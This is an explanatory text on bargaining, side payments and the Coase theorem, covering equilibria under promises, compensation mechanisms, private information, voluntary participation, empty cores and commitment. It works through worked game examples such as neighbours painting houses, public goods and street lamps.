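Jackson and Wilkie illustrate the model with a public good, which benefits both players no matter who pays for it. The players are again Alice and Bob, and each can contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3.

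| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Alice does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without side payments neither Alice nor Bob contributes. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.50 for contributing. If Bob contributes, Alice gets 2 by contributing and 1.50 by not contributing. If he doesn't, she gets 1.50 by contributing and 0 by not contributing. Contributing is now a dominant strategy for both, and each gets 2.

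But if Alice expects Bob to promise 2.50, she has a better promise to make. She offers to pay him 2.50 if she contributes, which cancels his offer, and 1.10 if he contributes and she doesn't. The payoffs then become:

| | Bob contributes | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Alice does not** | 2.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

Not contributing is again Alice's dominant strategy. Bob knows this, and he prefers 0.10 to 0, so he contributes alone. Alice gets 2.90 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

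A player's solo payoff is the most it can secure when it alone makes offers. Alice can secure almost 3 by paying Bob slightly more than 1 to contribute while she does not. She can't secure more than that. When only Bob contributes, they have 3 to share, and he would not accept less than 0. When both contribute, they have 4 to share, but she would have to give Bob all of it to keep him contributing, because he could get 4 by withholding his contribution.

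If Alice can predict Bob's offers, they cannot push her below her solo payoff of 3. She can promise to return every payment he promises, in exactly the same circumstances, and then add the offers she would have made alone. Bob can do the same. In an equilibrium with definite offers, each would therefore get at least 3, for a total of at least 6, but they have at most 4 to share. So no pair of definite offers is an equilibrium, including any that would lead both to contribute. Either player could choose offers at random, which would prevent the other from cancelling them exactly.

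This inefficiency arises even without hidden information, bargaining costs or broken contracts. The players could write contracts that lead to the efficient outcome, but they prefer others. Jackson and Wilkie find the same problem in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce. But side payments lead to efficiency in some versions of the tragedy of the commons and of Bertrand competition, where firms choose prices.

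### When both claims can be met

In the painting game, Alice's solo payoff is about 2. She keeps her house blue and pays Bob just over 1 to paint his yellow, which leaves her with almost $3 - 1 = 2$. Bob's solo payoff is also about 2. The two solo payoffs sum to 4, which is the total value of red and yellow houses to Alice and Bob.

Suppose each promises to pay the other exactly 1 for repainting. The payoffs are now:

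| | Bob paints green | Bob paints yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice paints blue** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice paints red** | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |

Each neighbour's payoff now depends only on the colour of the other's house, so red and yellow is an equilibrium. Neither neighbour can gain by changing their offer. If Alice offered less than 1, Bob would paint his house green. If she offered more, she would pay extra for something she was already getting.

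This equilibrium is delicate because each neighbour is indifferent about repainting and happens to choose the colour the other wants. Offering an extra cent would give the other neighbour a reason to repaint, but whoever offered it would prefer to save it. In practice, people who care more about the risk of a refusal than about a cent would probably pay it.

The exact fit doesn't depend on the scores 1 and 2. Recall that $a_i$ is the value of an agent's own colour and $b_i$ is the value it gets if its neighbour switches. When both switches are worth making, Alice's solo payoff is $a_A + b_A - a_B$ and Bob's is $a_B + b_B - a_A$. The two add up to

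$$b_A + b_B,$$

which is the total value of the double switch. If only one switch is worth making, the claims also add up to the largest available total.

The public good game is different because the value of one contribution depends on whether the other player contributes. For a prisoner's dilemma with equal players, we can work out exactly how much dependence is too much. Let $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ again be the payoffs for temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker", and suppose joint cooperation gives the largest total. A player who defects can pay $P - S$ to make the other cooperate, which leaves it with $T + S - P$. Definite offers can support joint cooperation only if this claim is no larger than $R$:

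$$T - R \leq P - S.$$

The left side is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the right side is what it gains by defecting on a defector. In the painting game both are 1. In the public good game they are 2 and 1. The second unit is worth less than the first, so a player loses less by withholding it.

The introduction to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a favourable example and a cautionary one. The favourable example is the painting game with 2 subtracted from every score, which mutual promises of 1 also solve. The cautionary example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

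| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Without payments, there is an equilibrium in which driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, which gives the largest total payoff, 3. Suppose driver 1 promises to pay driver 2 20 units if this outcome occurs. Going straight is then driver 1's dominant strategy, because swerving while driver 2 goes straight would cost her 20. Driver 2's best response is to swerve, so driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls to 2.

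Driver 1 never pays the 20. Her promise removes her own reason to give way, so it acts as a threat to driver 2 even though it looks like a gift. Jackson and Wilkie show that, because of such manipulation, some games that start with an efficient equilibrium have only inefficient ones once the players can make offers.

### Larger groups and other timings

Jackson and Wilkie's results are closer to Coase's view when there are three or more players. A simple construction shows why. Suppose three players are in an equilibrium, and each promises to pay each of the others a large sum $M$ if it abandons its own part in the equilibrium. A player who wants to bribe another to do so must cover a penalty of $2M$ and gets back only $M$. For a large enough $M$, the bribe isn't worth paying.

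With two players, the same promise gives no protection against bribes, because the briber would receive the entire penalty and could give it back. The bribe would then cost no more than it would without the penalty.

Groups of three or more players can protect an efficient equilibrium from the kind of manipulation that succeeds in Chicken, but they can protect an inefficient one in the same way. When three residents all expect nobody to contribute to a public good, each can promise to pay the others if he or she ever contributes. These promises would be odd, but no resident could gain by changing his or her own.

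The order of the offers also matters. *Alternate contracts for side payments* studies two-player games where players take turns making binding offers. Taking turns supports a certain type of efficiency in more cases than simultaneous offers do. Jackson and Wilkie consider their analysis fairly robust to the timing of the contracts, so the difference may be limited to particular kinds of offer and outcome.

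### Limiting what players may promise

If the trouble comes from too many possible promises, allowing fewer might help. *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities when Agents are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) proposes a "compensation mechanism" in which agents only announce prices. The agents must know how much their actions harm or benefit each other, but the regulator who runs the mechanism doesn't need to.

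In a simple example, a factory's smoke dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory sells its product for 12 a tonne. Producing $x$ tonnes costs the factory $x^2/2$ and does $x^2/2$ of damage to the laundry. Left alone, the factory produces 12 tonnes. The efficient amount is 6, because the last tonne then adds 6 to the factory's costs and 6 to the damage, which together equal the price of 12.

The mechanism has two stages.

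1. The factory and the laundry each announce a price per tonne for the damage, $p_F$ and $p_L$.
2. The factory chooses its output. It pays the laundry's price, $p_L$, on each tonne, plus a small penalty if the two announcements differ. The laundry receives the factory's price, $p_F$, on each tonne.

We can solve it by working backwards. The factory produces until the last tonne costs as much as it earns, so $x = 12 - p_L$. The factory's own announcement affects only its penalty, so the factory matches the laundry's price. The laundry receives $p_F$ per tonne and loses $x$ on the last one, so it sets $p_L$ to make the factory produce $x = p_F$ tonnes. These conditions all hold only if both prices are 6, and the factory then produces 6 tonnes.

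Neither side chooses the price at which it pays or receives money, so neither can profit from distorting that price directly. If the laundry exaggerated the damage and both prices were 10, the factory would produce only 2 tonnes. The laundry would then receive 10 for each tonne, although the last one did only 2 of damage, so it would want more smoke and would lower the price it chooses.

Varian proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the mechanism is efficient under fairly general conditions. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' plans remain sensible at every point in the game, including points they don't expect to reach. The main condition is that each agent can lead the other to make any nearby choice by setting the right price.

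Agents who know little about each other may also find this equilibrium by repetition. The factory copies the price that the laundry announced last time, and the laundry moves its price in whichever direction increases its profit. The prices settle at 6 if they start close to it and the adjustments are small enough. The firms could also collude against the regulator, with the factory naming a high price and the laundry a low one, so the penalty for disagreement has to be large enough to prevent this.

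The mechanism makes the outcome efficient, but both sides might not agree to it. The factory makes 72 when left alone and 18 under the mechanism, while the laundry goes from losing 72 to gaining 18. If the factory had a right to pollute, it would accept the mechanism only in return for a separate payment of more than 54, and the laundry would be willing to pay up to 90.

Varian has a simpler version for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player promises to pay the other for cooperating, as Alice and Bob do when they promise 1 in the painting game. In the public good game, promises of 2 can support joint contribution. If Alice promised less, Bob might stop contributing while she kept contributing to earn his 2, leaving her with 1.

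Both solutions rule out promises that depend on the payer's own action. In the public good game, Alice could have cancelled Bob's offer only by promising him money if *she* contributed. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the difference between their results and the earlier, more optimistic ones to this restriction. A player who could make such a promise would want to, so somebody has to enforce the restriction.

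Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) restrict the contract even further, to a single number: the fixed proportion of their rewards that players commit in advance to share. In the painting game, repainting becomes a dominant strategy once each neighbour gives the other more than a third of its score. The public good game requires more than two fifths, because free-riding on a contributor is more tempting there.

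### Contracts that need agreement

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, nobody can refuse a promise, whereas an ordinary contract takes effect only if both parties sign it. Given the choice, Bob might have refused Alice's offer to return his 2.50, since it cancelled the promise he hoped would make her contribute.

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model contract negotiations between people who each have the right to take any action. With two players, every equilibrium that meets the paper's consistency requirement is efficient, whether or not the players have to negotiate. This result is much closer to Coase's claim than the one for simultaneous promises.

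With more than two players, the result still holds if everyone must take part. If players can stay out of the negotiations, in some situations every such equilibrium is inefficient, because some players prefer to stay out and benefit from an agreement among the others. Groups then tend to provide too little of a public good.

Ellingsen and Paltseva propose changing who owns the actions. If an action requires an asset, such as a boat or a piece of land, the group can own the asset jointly, so that nobody can act outside the agreement without the group's consent. This restores efficiency by removing some of the separate control that caused the problem, much as giving the neighbours a mutual veto over house colours would.

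Group size therefore has opposite effects in the two models. A third player helps when the danger is a one-sided promise, because bribes become more expensive, but hurts when the danger is that someone stays out of the agreement, because two players can make a deal from which the third benefits without signing.

### Small promises in many rounds

Geffner and colleagues keep one-sided promises but limit their size. They begin with a game that has only one equilibrium.

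| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Both players choose A and get 0, although they could share 7 if both chose B. In one round of unlimited promises, player 1 has little reason to pay more than it takes to keep player 2 from abandoning B. A payment of just over 1 would be enough, but would leave player 2 with about −2, which is worse than having no contract.

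If the players could vote to cancel all promises before choosing their actions, they could reach a better division. Player 1 promises to pay 6 if both choose B, which leaves them with 4 and 3. If she promises anything else, both vote to cancel and then choose A. But Geffner and colleagues find it unrealistic to assume that players can cancel other people's binding contracts.

Their own protocol therefore works in rounds:

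1. Each player promises further payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a total of $\delta$ per outcome in that round. It can promise the money to other players or promise to destroy it.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which are binding.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

With a limit of 1 per round, player 1 can promise the 6 in six equal steps. If she skips a step or promises something else, player 2 votes to stop and both choose A. A player who abandons A alone loses 2, so a single promise of at most 1 can't undo this punishment.

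The protocol also leads to the efficient outcome in the public good game where simultaneous promises fail. Suppose the limit is 0.25. In each round, Alice and Bob each promise to destroy another 0.25 if they don't contribute and the other does. After nine rounds, free-riding on a contributor yields $4 - 2.25 = 1.75$, which is less than the 2 from joint contribution. Both then contribute, and neither has to destroy anything.

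Suppose Alice tries her earlier trick and offers to pay Bob for contributing alone. She can offer only 0.25 in one round, but he would lose 1 by contributing. Bob votes to stop, nobody contributes, and Alice gets 0 instead of the 2 she was about to earn. The limit prevents her from making her whole claim before Bob can react. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, where each side gives up a few weapons at a time so neither is ever badly exposed.

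Their main theorem applies to any finite game with a "non-degenerate" Nash equilibrium, which is roughly one that survives small changes in the payoffs. Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s payoff in that equilibrium and $w_{\max}$ the largest total payoff in the game. Take any division $x_1, \dots, x_n$ such that

$$x_1 + \dots + x_n = w_{\max} \quad \text{and} \quad x_i > u_i \text{ for every player } i.$$

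Then for some limit $\delta > 0$, the protocol has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player gets $x_i$. A second theorem covers players who can destroy money but can't pay each other. They can still reach any outcome that all of them strictly prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The condition on the equilibrium excludes few games, but one of the paper's examples shows why it is needed. Both players get 5 in an equilibrium where player 1 is indifferent between two actions. A tiny promise from her destroys that equilibrium and leads to an outcome worth 9 to her and 2 to the other player. The threat to return to the original equilibrium then fails because that equilibrium no longer exists.

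Efficiency is possible under the protocol, but not certain. The public good game also has an equilibrium in which both players promise nothing, vote to stop at once and contribute nothing. If each expects the other to vote to stop, neither can change the outcome by voting differently. There are also many ways to divide the gains, and each player prefers a different one.

Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gains, and provide the exact steps so that players don't have to discover them. They also point out that bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones, since anyone can stop after the first small round. This is an advantage over unlimited promises, which can make a player much worse off all at once.

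The punishments may also not be credible. If player 1 in the A-and-B game stops after promising 4 instead of 6, both players choosing B is an equilibrium worth 6 to her and 1 to player 2, but under the protocol they are supposed to choose A and get 0. If player 1 expects player 2 to accept the smaller promise and choose B anyway, she has no reason to promise the full amount. The theorem allows a division that is generous to player 2, but player 2 can count on it only if the threat to give up a smaller gain is believable.

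The protocol may also need many rounds. It needs more when there are more players, more actions or larger payoffs, and halving the limit doubles the number of rounds. The proof shows that a small enough limit exists but gives no practical estimate of it. The proof also assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs, and the authors leave open whether the results extend to private information.

Someone also has to stop the players from making larger promises outside the protocol. Jackson and Wilkie expected institutions to develop where free contracting fails, including limits on the contracts people may write, third parties who hold a deposit, and binding arbitration. The round-by-round limit is one such institution. The players keep control of their own actions, but the limit restricts the contracts they can make about those actions.

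### Experiments with people

Bar-Gill and Engel tested in the laboratory whether efficient bargaining requires perfect property rights. Their results suggest that property rights have only a limited effect on efficiency. If that holds more widely, people may reach efficient bargains under weaker conditions than the theorem assumes. Rights could still strongly affect how people divide the gains.

The economists James Andreoni and Hal Varian tested the compensation mechanism, in which each player in a prisoner's dilemma can promise to pay the other for cooperating. Varian said the early results converged quickly on the predicted, efficient outcome. Players could make only this kind of promise, so the experiment tested whether they could find the right payment. It could not show whether they would have preferred a promise like Alice's, which cancels the other player's offer and leaves him to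 contribute alone.

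## What do private information and refusal to take part do to contracts?

In the bargains considered so far, the agents know each other's payoffs, but usually agents know only their own. If Bob offers Alice \$1.50 to repaint her house and she holds out for \$3, he can't tell whether she is bluffing.

Mechanism design is the study of which rules can produce a desired outcome when people have private information of this kind. A mechanism turns the agents' reports or offers into a decision and a set of payments. Economists usually want it to meet three conditions:

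- Incentive compatibility: each agent does best by reporting its stake honestly if it expects the others to do so.
- Voluntary participation: no agent, whatever its stake, expects to do worse under the mechanism than by staying out of it.
- Budget balance: the agents' payments to each other add up to zero, so no outsider has to put money in.

### Sole control with hidden stakes

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who wants it, neither of whom knows what it is worth to the other. Alice and Bob fit this description, with control over the color of Alice's walls as the object. Let $a$ be the value to Alice of keeping the walls blue, and $b$ the value to Bob of having them red. Repainting is efficient whenever $b > a$.

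Suppose the two stakes are independent, each can take any value in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can then meet all three conditions and also have the house repainted exactly when $b > a$. The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including ordinary haggling, because a mediator could ask Alice and Bob for their stakes and do for them whatever they would have done in an equilibrium of the haggling. They would have no reason to lie to the mediator.

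The reason is easiest to see when each stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under an efficient mechanism, Bob gets his way with probability 0.6 if his stake is 0.6. If his stake were 0.61, he could still report 0.6. His chance of getting red walls and his expected payment would be the same, but he would value the walls 0.01 more. He will therefore report 0.61 only if he expects to gain at least $0.6 \times 0.01$ more than he would with a stake of 0.6. Adding up such steps from 0 shows that Bob must expect a gain of at least $b^2/2$ with a stake of $b$. By the same reasoning, Alice must expect a gain of at least $(1-a)^2/2$ with a stake of $a$.

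Averaged over all possible stakes, each of these amounts is 1/6, so together the neighbours need 1/3. But efficient repainting produces an average gain of only

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^b (b-a)\,da\,db = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

The missing 1/6 is the smallest outside subsidy that would make efficiency possible. The neighbours wouldn't need a subsidy if they had to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found mechanisms that are efficient, honest and balanced, but some people expect to lose under them. If Alice and Bob split the missing sum equally, an Alice who would never repaint and a Bob who didn't care about her walls would each pay 1/12 on average and get nothing for it.

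### How much do the neighbours lose?

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had analysed a simple way to bargain. Alice and Bob each write down a price at the same time. If Bob's price is higher, Alice repaints and he pays her the average of the two prices. Otherwise nothing happens.

With uniform stakes, one equilibrium is for Alice to ask for $\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and for Bob to offer $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$. Suppose her stake is 0.5 and his is 0.7. She asks for about 0.58, he offers 0.55, and they miss a gain of 0.2. If his stake were 0.8, he would offer about 0.62 and they would settle on 0.60. In general, they make a deal only if

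$$b \geq a + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

They miss 7 out of 16 worthwhile deals, but only those with small gains. The gap $x = b - a$ has density $1 - x$ for positive $x$, so the fraction of the possible gain that they obtain is

$$\frac{\int_{1/4}^1 x(1-x)\,dx}{\int_0^1 x(1-x)\,dx} = \frac{9/64}{1/6} = \frac{27}{32},$$

or about 84%. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average. Alice and Bob could easily do worse, even with the same rules. If she always asks for 1 and he always offers 0, neither gains by changing their price, and they never make a deal.

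A profit-seeking broker would also do worse. If the neighbours can deal only through a broker, the broker's most profitable scheme produces a deal only when Bob's stake exceeds Alice's by at least 1/2. This scheme achieves half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps part of it.

Bargaining over both houses at once doesn't remove the difficulty if all four stakes are independent. Alice might be someone who would never repaint her own house and doesn't care about Bob's. She would then gain nothing from either deal and wouldn't help to cover the shortfall.

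### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether repainting is worthwhile. If Alice's stake is never above \$1 and Bob's is never below \$2, a fixed price of \$1.50 always works, even if they know nothing more about each other's stakes. The theorem also requires that each stake can take any value in its interval. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where this condition fails: the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade and no others.

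Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, question the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to people however rich they are and whether or not they get the object. They find that without it, efficient trade is possible if people's utility does not respond too strongly to their private information. In a later version, they add that efficient trade is also possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay, and they consider the required levels realistic. Their paper is the most direct reply to the theorem because it keeps one seller and one buyer.

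Competition also helps. Garratt and Pycia cite several papers showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. This doesn't help Bob much, because only Alice can sell him a change to her walls.

### Dividing the control

Sole control is itself part of the obstacle. Alice is certain to be the seller and Bob the buyer, so she has a reason to exaggerate her stake and he has a reason to understate his. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) studied the case where several people own shares of an asset and one of them is to end up with all of it.

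For a house colour, we can treat Alice's share $r$ as the probability that she chooses the colour if no deal is made. Bob chooses with probability $1-r$. Neither now knows whether they will end up buying or selling control. Someone who exaggerates may overpay for it, and someone who understates may sell it too cheaply. With uniform stakes, a voluntary and balanced mechanism can always be efficient exactly when

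$$r^2 + (1-r)^2 \leq \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which allows a largest share of about 79%. Sole control makes the left side 1, so it fails the test.

In Cramton and colleagues' bidding game for equal shares, Alice and Bob each submit a bid, the higher bidder chooses the colour, and each pays their bid to the other. In equilibrium, an agent with stake $v$ bids $v^2/2$. Stakes of 0.5 for Alice and 0.7 for Bob led to no deal before. In this game, Alice bids 0.125 and Bob bids 0.245, so he chooses red and pays her the difference, 0.12.

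Alice does worse than the 0.25 she would have expected from a coin toss. But before she knew Bob's bid, she expected about 0.29 from the game, so she had a reason to take part. The bargaining also has to come before the toss, because once the coin has landed, one neighbour has sole control and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies again. Cramton and colleagues use the same argument against allocating telephone licences by lottery and letting the winners resell them.

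Cramton and colleagues prove that equal shares allow efficiency whenever everyone's stake is drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. They also prove that sole ownership never allows it. If the shares are unequal, the larger owner needs a payment before the bidding. They call it disappointing that the right payment depends on the distribution, which the designer may know less well than the players do.

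In the neighbours' case, a more serious objection is that dividing control takes something from Alice. If blue walls are worth 1 to her, sole control guarantees her 1, while the bidding game with equal shares gives her 2/3 on average. She takes part willingly only because the alternative is now a coin toss over her own walls. The result therefore shows how to assign control to achieve efficiency, but it doesn't give someone who already has sole control a reason to share it.

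Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, reaches a similar conclusion for public goods, where the success of voluntary bargaining is closely related to the structure of property rights. Some of the arrangements he identifies are efficient and fully voluntary, while others achieve efficiency by slightly coercing people into taking part.

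### Staying away from the talks

Even without private information, people may refuse to bargain. Economists' usual version of the Coase theorem assumes that everyone affected takes part in the bargaining. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that this assumption overlooks the freedom to stay out, which is part of what "voluntary" means. In their model, people first decide separately whether to join, and then only those who joined bargain with each other.

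To see the difficulty, suppose a street lamp costs 3 and is worth 2 to each resident, so it is worth buying for any two residents together but not for one alone. The residents who attend a meeting buy the lamp if at least two come, and they split the cost equally. Everyone enjoys the light, including those who stayed at home.

If nothing distinguishes the residents, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each attends with the same probability $p$. Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, each must be indifferent between attending and staying away. Adding up this condition over all the residents gives

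$$2 \times 2 \times P(\text{exactly two attend}) = 3 \times P(\text{at least two attend}).$$

The left side is a resident's expected benefit from attending, which makes a difference only when exactly two turn up. The right side is the expected bill. With three residents, the equation gives $p = 1/2$, and larger groups do worse.

| Residents | Chance that each attends | Chance that they buy the lamp |
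|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 31% | 37% |
| 6 | 18% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% |

With ten residents, the lamp is worth 20 to the street and costs 3, but three times out of four they don't get it. The chance that they get it levels off at about 19% as the number of residents grows. Nobody attending is also an equilibrium for every group size.

The decline can be steeper when more people are needed. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) studies a related game in which contributors lose their money if too few others contribute. Nöldeke and Peña prove that if the project needs more than one contributor, the chance of success in the best equilibrium where everyone acts alike always falls as the group grows. If it needs six, and contributing costs a fifth of what the good is worth to each person, the chance drops to zero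 in groups of more than 22.

One reply is that the lamp game also has efficient equilibria. Any two residents could attend while everyone else stays at home. Each of the two gains 0.5 and would gain nothing by staying at home instead. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, say it is somewhat unclear why the players in Dixit and Olson's game could not coordinate on such an outcome. But each resident would rather stay at home and gain 2, so the residents would need some way to choose the two who pay.

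Another possible remedy is an agreement that takes effect only if every resident signs. Nobody could then gain by staying away, because the agreement would fail without their signature. But if eight of the ten turned up, they would each be better off scrapping the clause and buying the lamp anyway. A resident who foresees this can safely stay at home. Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion. They find fully efficient outcomes without it, but report that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

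A defender of Coase could also object that the lamp's buyers can't keep other people from using the light, so their property rights are incomplete. Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example of a good whose owner can exclude others. Two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The high-quality cable gives the larger total gain, 16 rather than 15, and each family would gain 8 if they bought it together.

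Suppose instead that family A refuses to discuss the purchase. Family B knows that A will want access later and that the two families will then split the value of that access equally. B would gain $24 - 32 + 12 = 4$ from the better cable and $20 - 25 + 10 = 5$ from the worse one, so it buys the worse one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have got by cooperating.

If either A or B refuses, the other does best to go ahead alone, and the families end up with the wrong cable. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random, but it doesn't reliably lead to the right cable either.

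This seems to clash with Ellingsen and Paltseva's later result that two players bargain efficiently, but the outcome depends on what a refusal involves. In the island example, family A can commit itself not to hear any offer until the cable is in place, but it then also gives up making an offer of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the first assumption uncontroversial and the second more debatable.

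Alice and Bob have no such reason to avoid negotiating. If Bob refuses to discuss Alice's walls, they remain blue. Refusing benefits someone only when others will provide something useful anyway, as they do with a lamp or a cable.

But the neighbours might still stay away if preparing for the talks is costly. According to *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001), costs that people must pay before they negotiate can prevent a deal. Suppose a bargain would bring a total gain of 1, to be split equally, but preparing for it costs Alice 0.6 and Bob 0.1. Alice stays at home because her share of 0.5 wouldn't cover her cost, although the deal would bring a net gain of 0.3. Bob could offer to cover part of her cost, but they would have to negotiate that too, at a further cost.

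### Coalitions that keep breaking up

With three or more parties, everyone may take part in the bargaining and still fail to agree. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example with three firms, two of which, A and B, harm the third, C. Total profit is highest when A and B shut down, which leaves \$40,000 for the three firms to share. The table shows what each firm or group of firms can earn without the others.

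| Group | Profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | \$3,000 |
| B alone | \$8,000 |
| C alone | \$24,000 |
| A and B | \$15,000 |
| A and C | \$31,000 |
| B and C | \$36,000 |
| All three | \$40,000 |

The core of such a game is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving. To keep every pair from leaving, A and B must together receive at least \$15,000, A and C at least \$31,000, and B and C at least \$36,000. These minimums add up to \$82,000. Each firm belongs to two of the pairs, so the three firms together would need at least half that amount, or \$41,000. They have only \$40,000, so the core is empty.

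Any proposed deal therefore gives some pair a reason to leave. Suppose A and C make a deal that gives A \$5,000 and C \$26,000, which leaves B with \$8,000. B can offer C \$27,000 and keep \$9,000, so C switches. A is left with \$3,000 but can offer B \$10,000 and keep \$5,000. C, now alone with \$24,000, can win A back with \$6,000, and so on.

The assignment of rights matters here, contrary to the Coase theorem. If C had the right to stop A and B from operating, it could earn the whole \$40,000 alone. No group could do better by leaving, so the core would no longer be empty.

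According to Vind's *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (1992), Aivazian and Callen concluded that the Coase theorem cannot be proved if the core is empty. Ellingsen and Paltseva, following a reply by Coase, object that an empty core gives no prediction at all, so it doesn't predict inefficiency. The three firms might still settle on the efficient arrangement, for example by signing a binding contract that no pair can leave afterwards. An empty core means only that some pair could have made a better deal before signing.

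Transaction costs usually obstruct bargaining, but they might help here. Guzzini and Palestrini, in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, add a cost of switching arrangements, which they link to reputation and which may arise when bargaining goes on endlessly. In the three-firm example, a fairly small cost makes a stable deal possible. If leaving costs each pair \$667 in total, no pair gains by leaving a deal that gives about \$4,667 to A, \$9,667 to B and \$25,667 to C.

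In *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, Robson (2012) shows that three-party bargaining of this kind is equivalent to a majority game in which the players have unequal positions. He uses this equivalence to identify every case in which the core is empty. The core can't be empty when only Alice and Bob bargain, because it includes any split of their gain that leaves both better off than before.

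### Signing for fear of being left out

People who don't sign a contract may be hurt by it, as Carol was by the neighbours' red house. The risk of such harm can also push people into signing contracts that are bad for all of them. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) studies one party, the principal, who contracts separately with many agents, each of whom may be affected by the others' contracts.

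Suppose a company offers burglar alarms to two neighbours, Alice and Bob. A burglar will rob one of their houses and take 4. If only one house has an alarm, he robs the other. If both houses have one or neither does, he picks at random, so each neighbour expects to lose 2. Each alarm costs the company 1 to install and can only change which house he robs.

An alarm is worth 2 to Alice whether or not Bob has one, because it reduces her expected loss from 2 to 0 if he doesn't and from 4 to 2 if he does. The same is true for Bob. The company can therefore charge each of them almost 2 and make a profit of almost 2, even though the neighbours are robbed as often as before.

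If the company charges each neighbour as much as they will pay, its profit is

$$W - (R_A + R_B),$$

where $W$ is the total payoff of all three parties, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are what Alice and Bob would get by refusing while the other's contract stood. Selling two alarms lowers $W$ from −4 to −6 but lowers each neighbour's payoff from refusing from −2 to −4. If refusing always left them with −2, the company could make a profit only by raising $W$, so it wouldn't sell either alarm. This agrees with Segal's general result that, when everyone can see the offers, the inefficiency comes entirely from the effects on people who don't sign.

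The problem remains when the offers are secret, but the inefficiency then depends on how the agents' contracts affect each other at the efficient outcome. In the example, having no alarms is efficient, but the company and Alice could still gain 1 between them from a secret sale because the resulting loss of 2 would fall on Bob.

Segal also finds that the principal can restore efficiency by making its dealings with each agent depend on what the other agents say, and by threatening anyone who refuses with the harshest possible punishment. The alarm company could ask each neighbour for almost 2 in return for installing no alarms, and threaten that if one refused, the other would get a free alarm. Both would pay, and nobody would waste money on alarms.

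The outcome is efficient, but Alice and Bob are no better off than when they bought the alarms, and the company earns twice as much. The threat also works only if each neighbour's answer clearly determines what happens. Segal finds that this can fail in large groups if noise fades too slowly as the group grows.

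## Can conditional commitments replace an enforced contract?

A contract needs a court or some other outsider to punish whoever breaks it. Agents who can bind themselves before they act may not need such an outsider. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in the 1950s that a player can gain by making a commitment. One way to commit is to hand the decision to a representative, with an instruction that the player can't withdraw.

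Such a commitment can help a player who is the only one to make it, but hurt both players if they both make it. In a game from the same paper, Alice and Bob both want something that only one of them can have, such as custody of a child. Each can insist or yield.

| | Bob insists | Bob yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Alice yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Alice irrevocably instructs her lawyer to insist, Bob does best to yield, and she gets 3. But Bob can give his lawyer the same instruction. If both do so before learning of the other's instruction, both get 0, which is worse for each than yielding.

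In the painting game, an unconditional commitment doesn't help even the agent who makes it, because Bob paints green whichever colour Alice commits to.

### Moving first

The simplest way to commit is to act first, but whether this helps depends on who does. Suppose there is one copy of the book, and Prude must either read it now or pass it to Lewd, who will read it. Prude would rather read it himself, so he does, and the outcome is efficient without a contract. If Lewd chooses first, he reads the book because he knows that Prude would leave it unread, and the outcome is inefficient.

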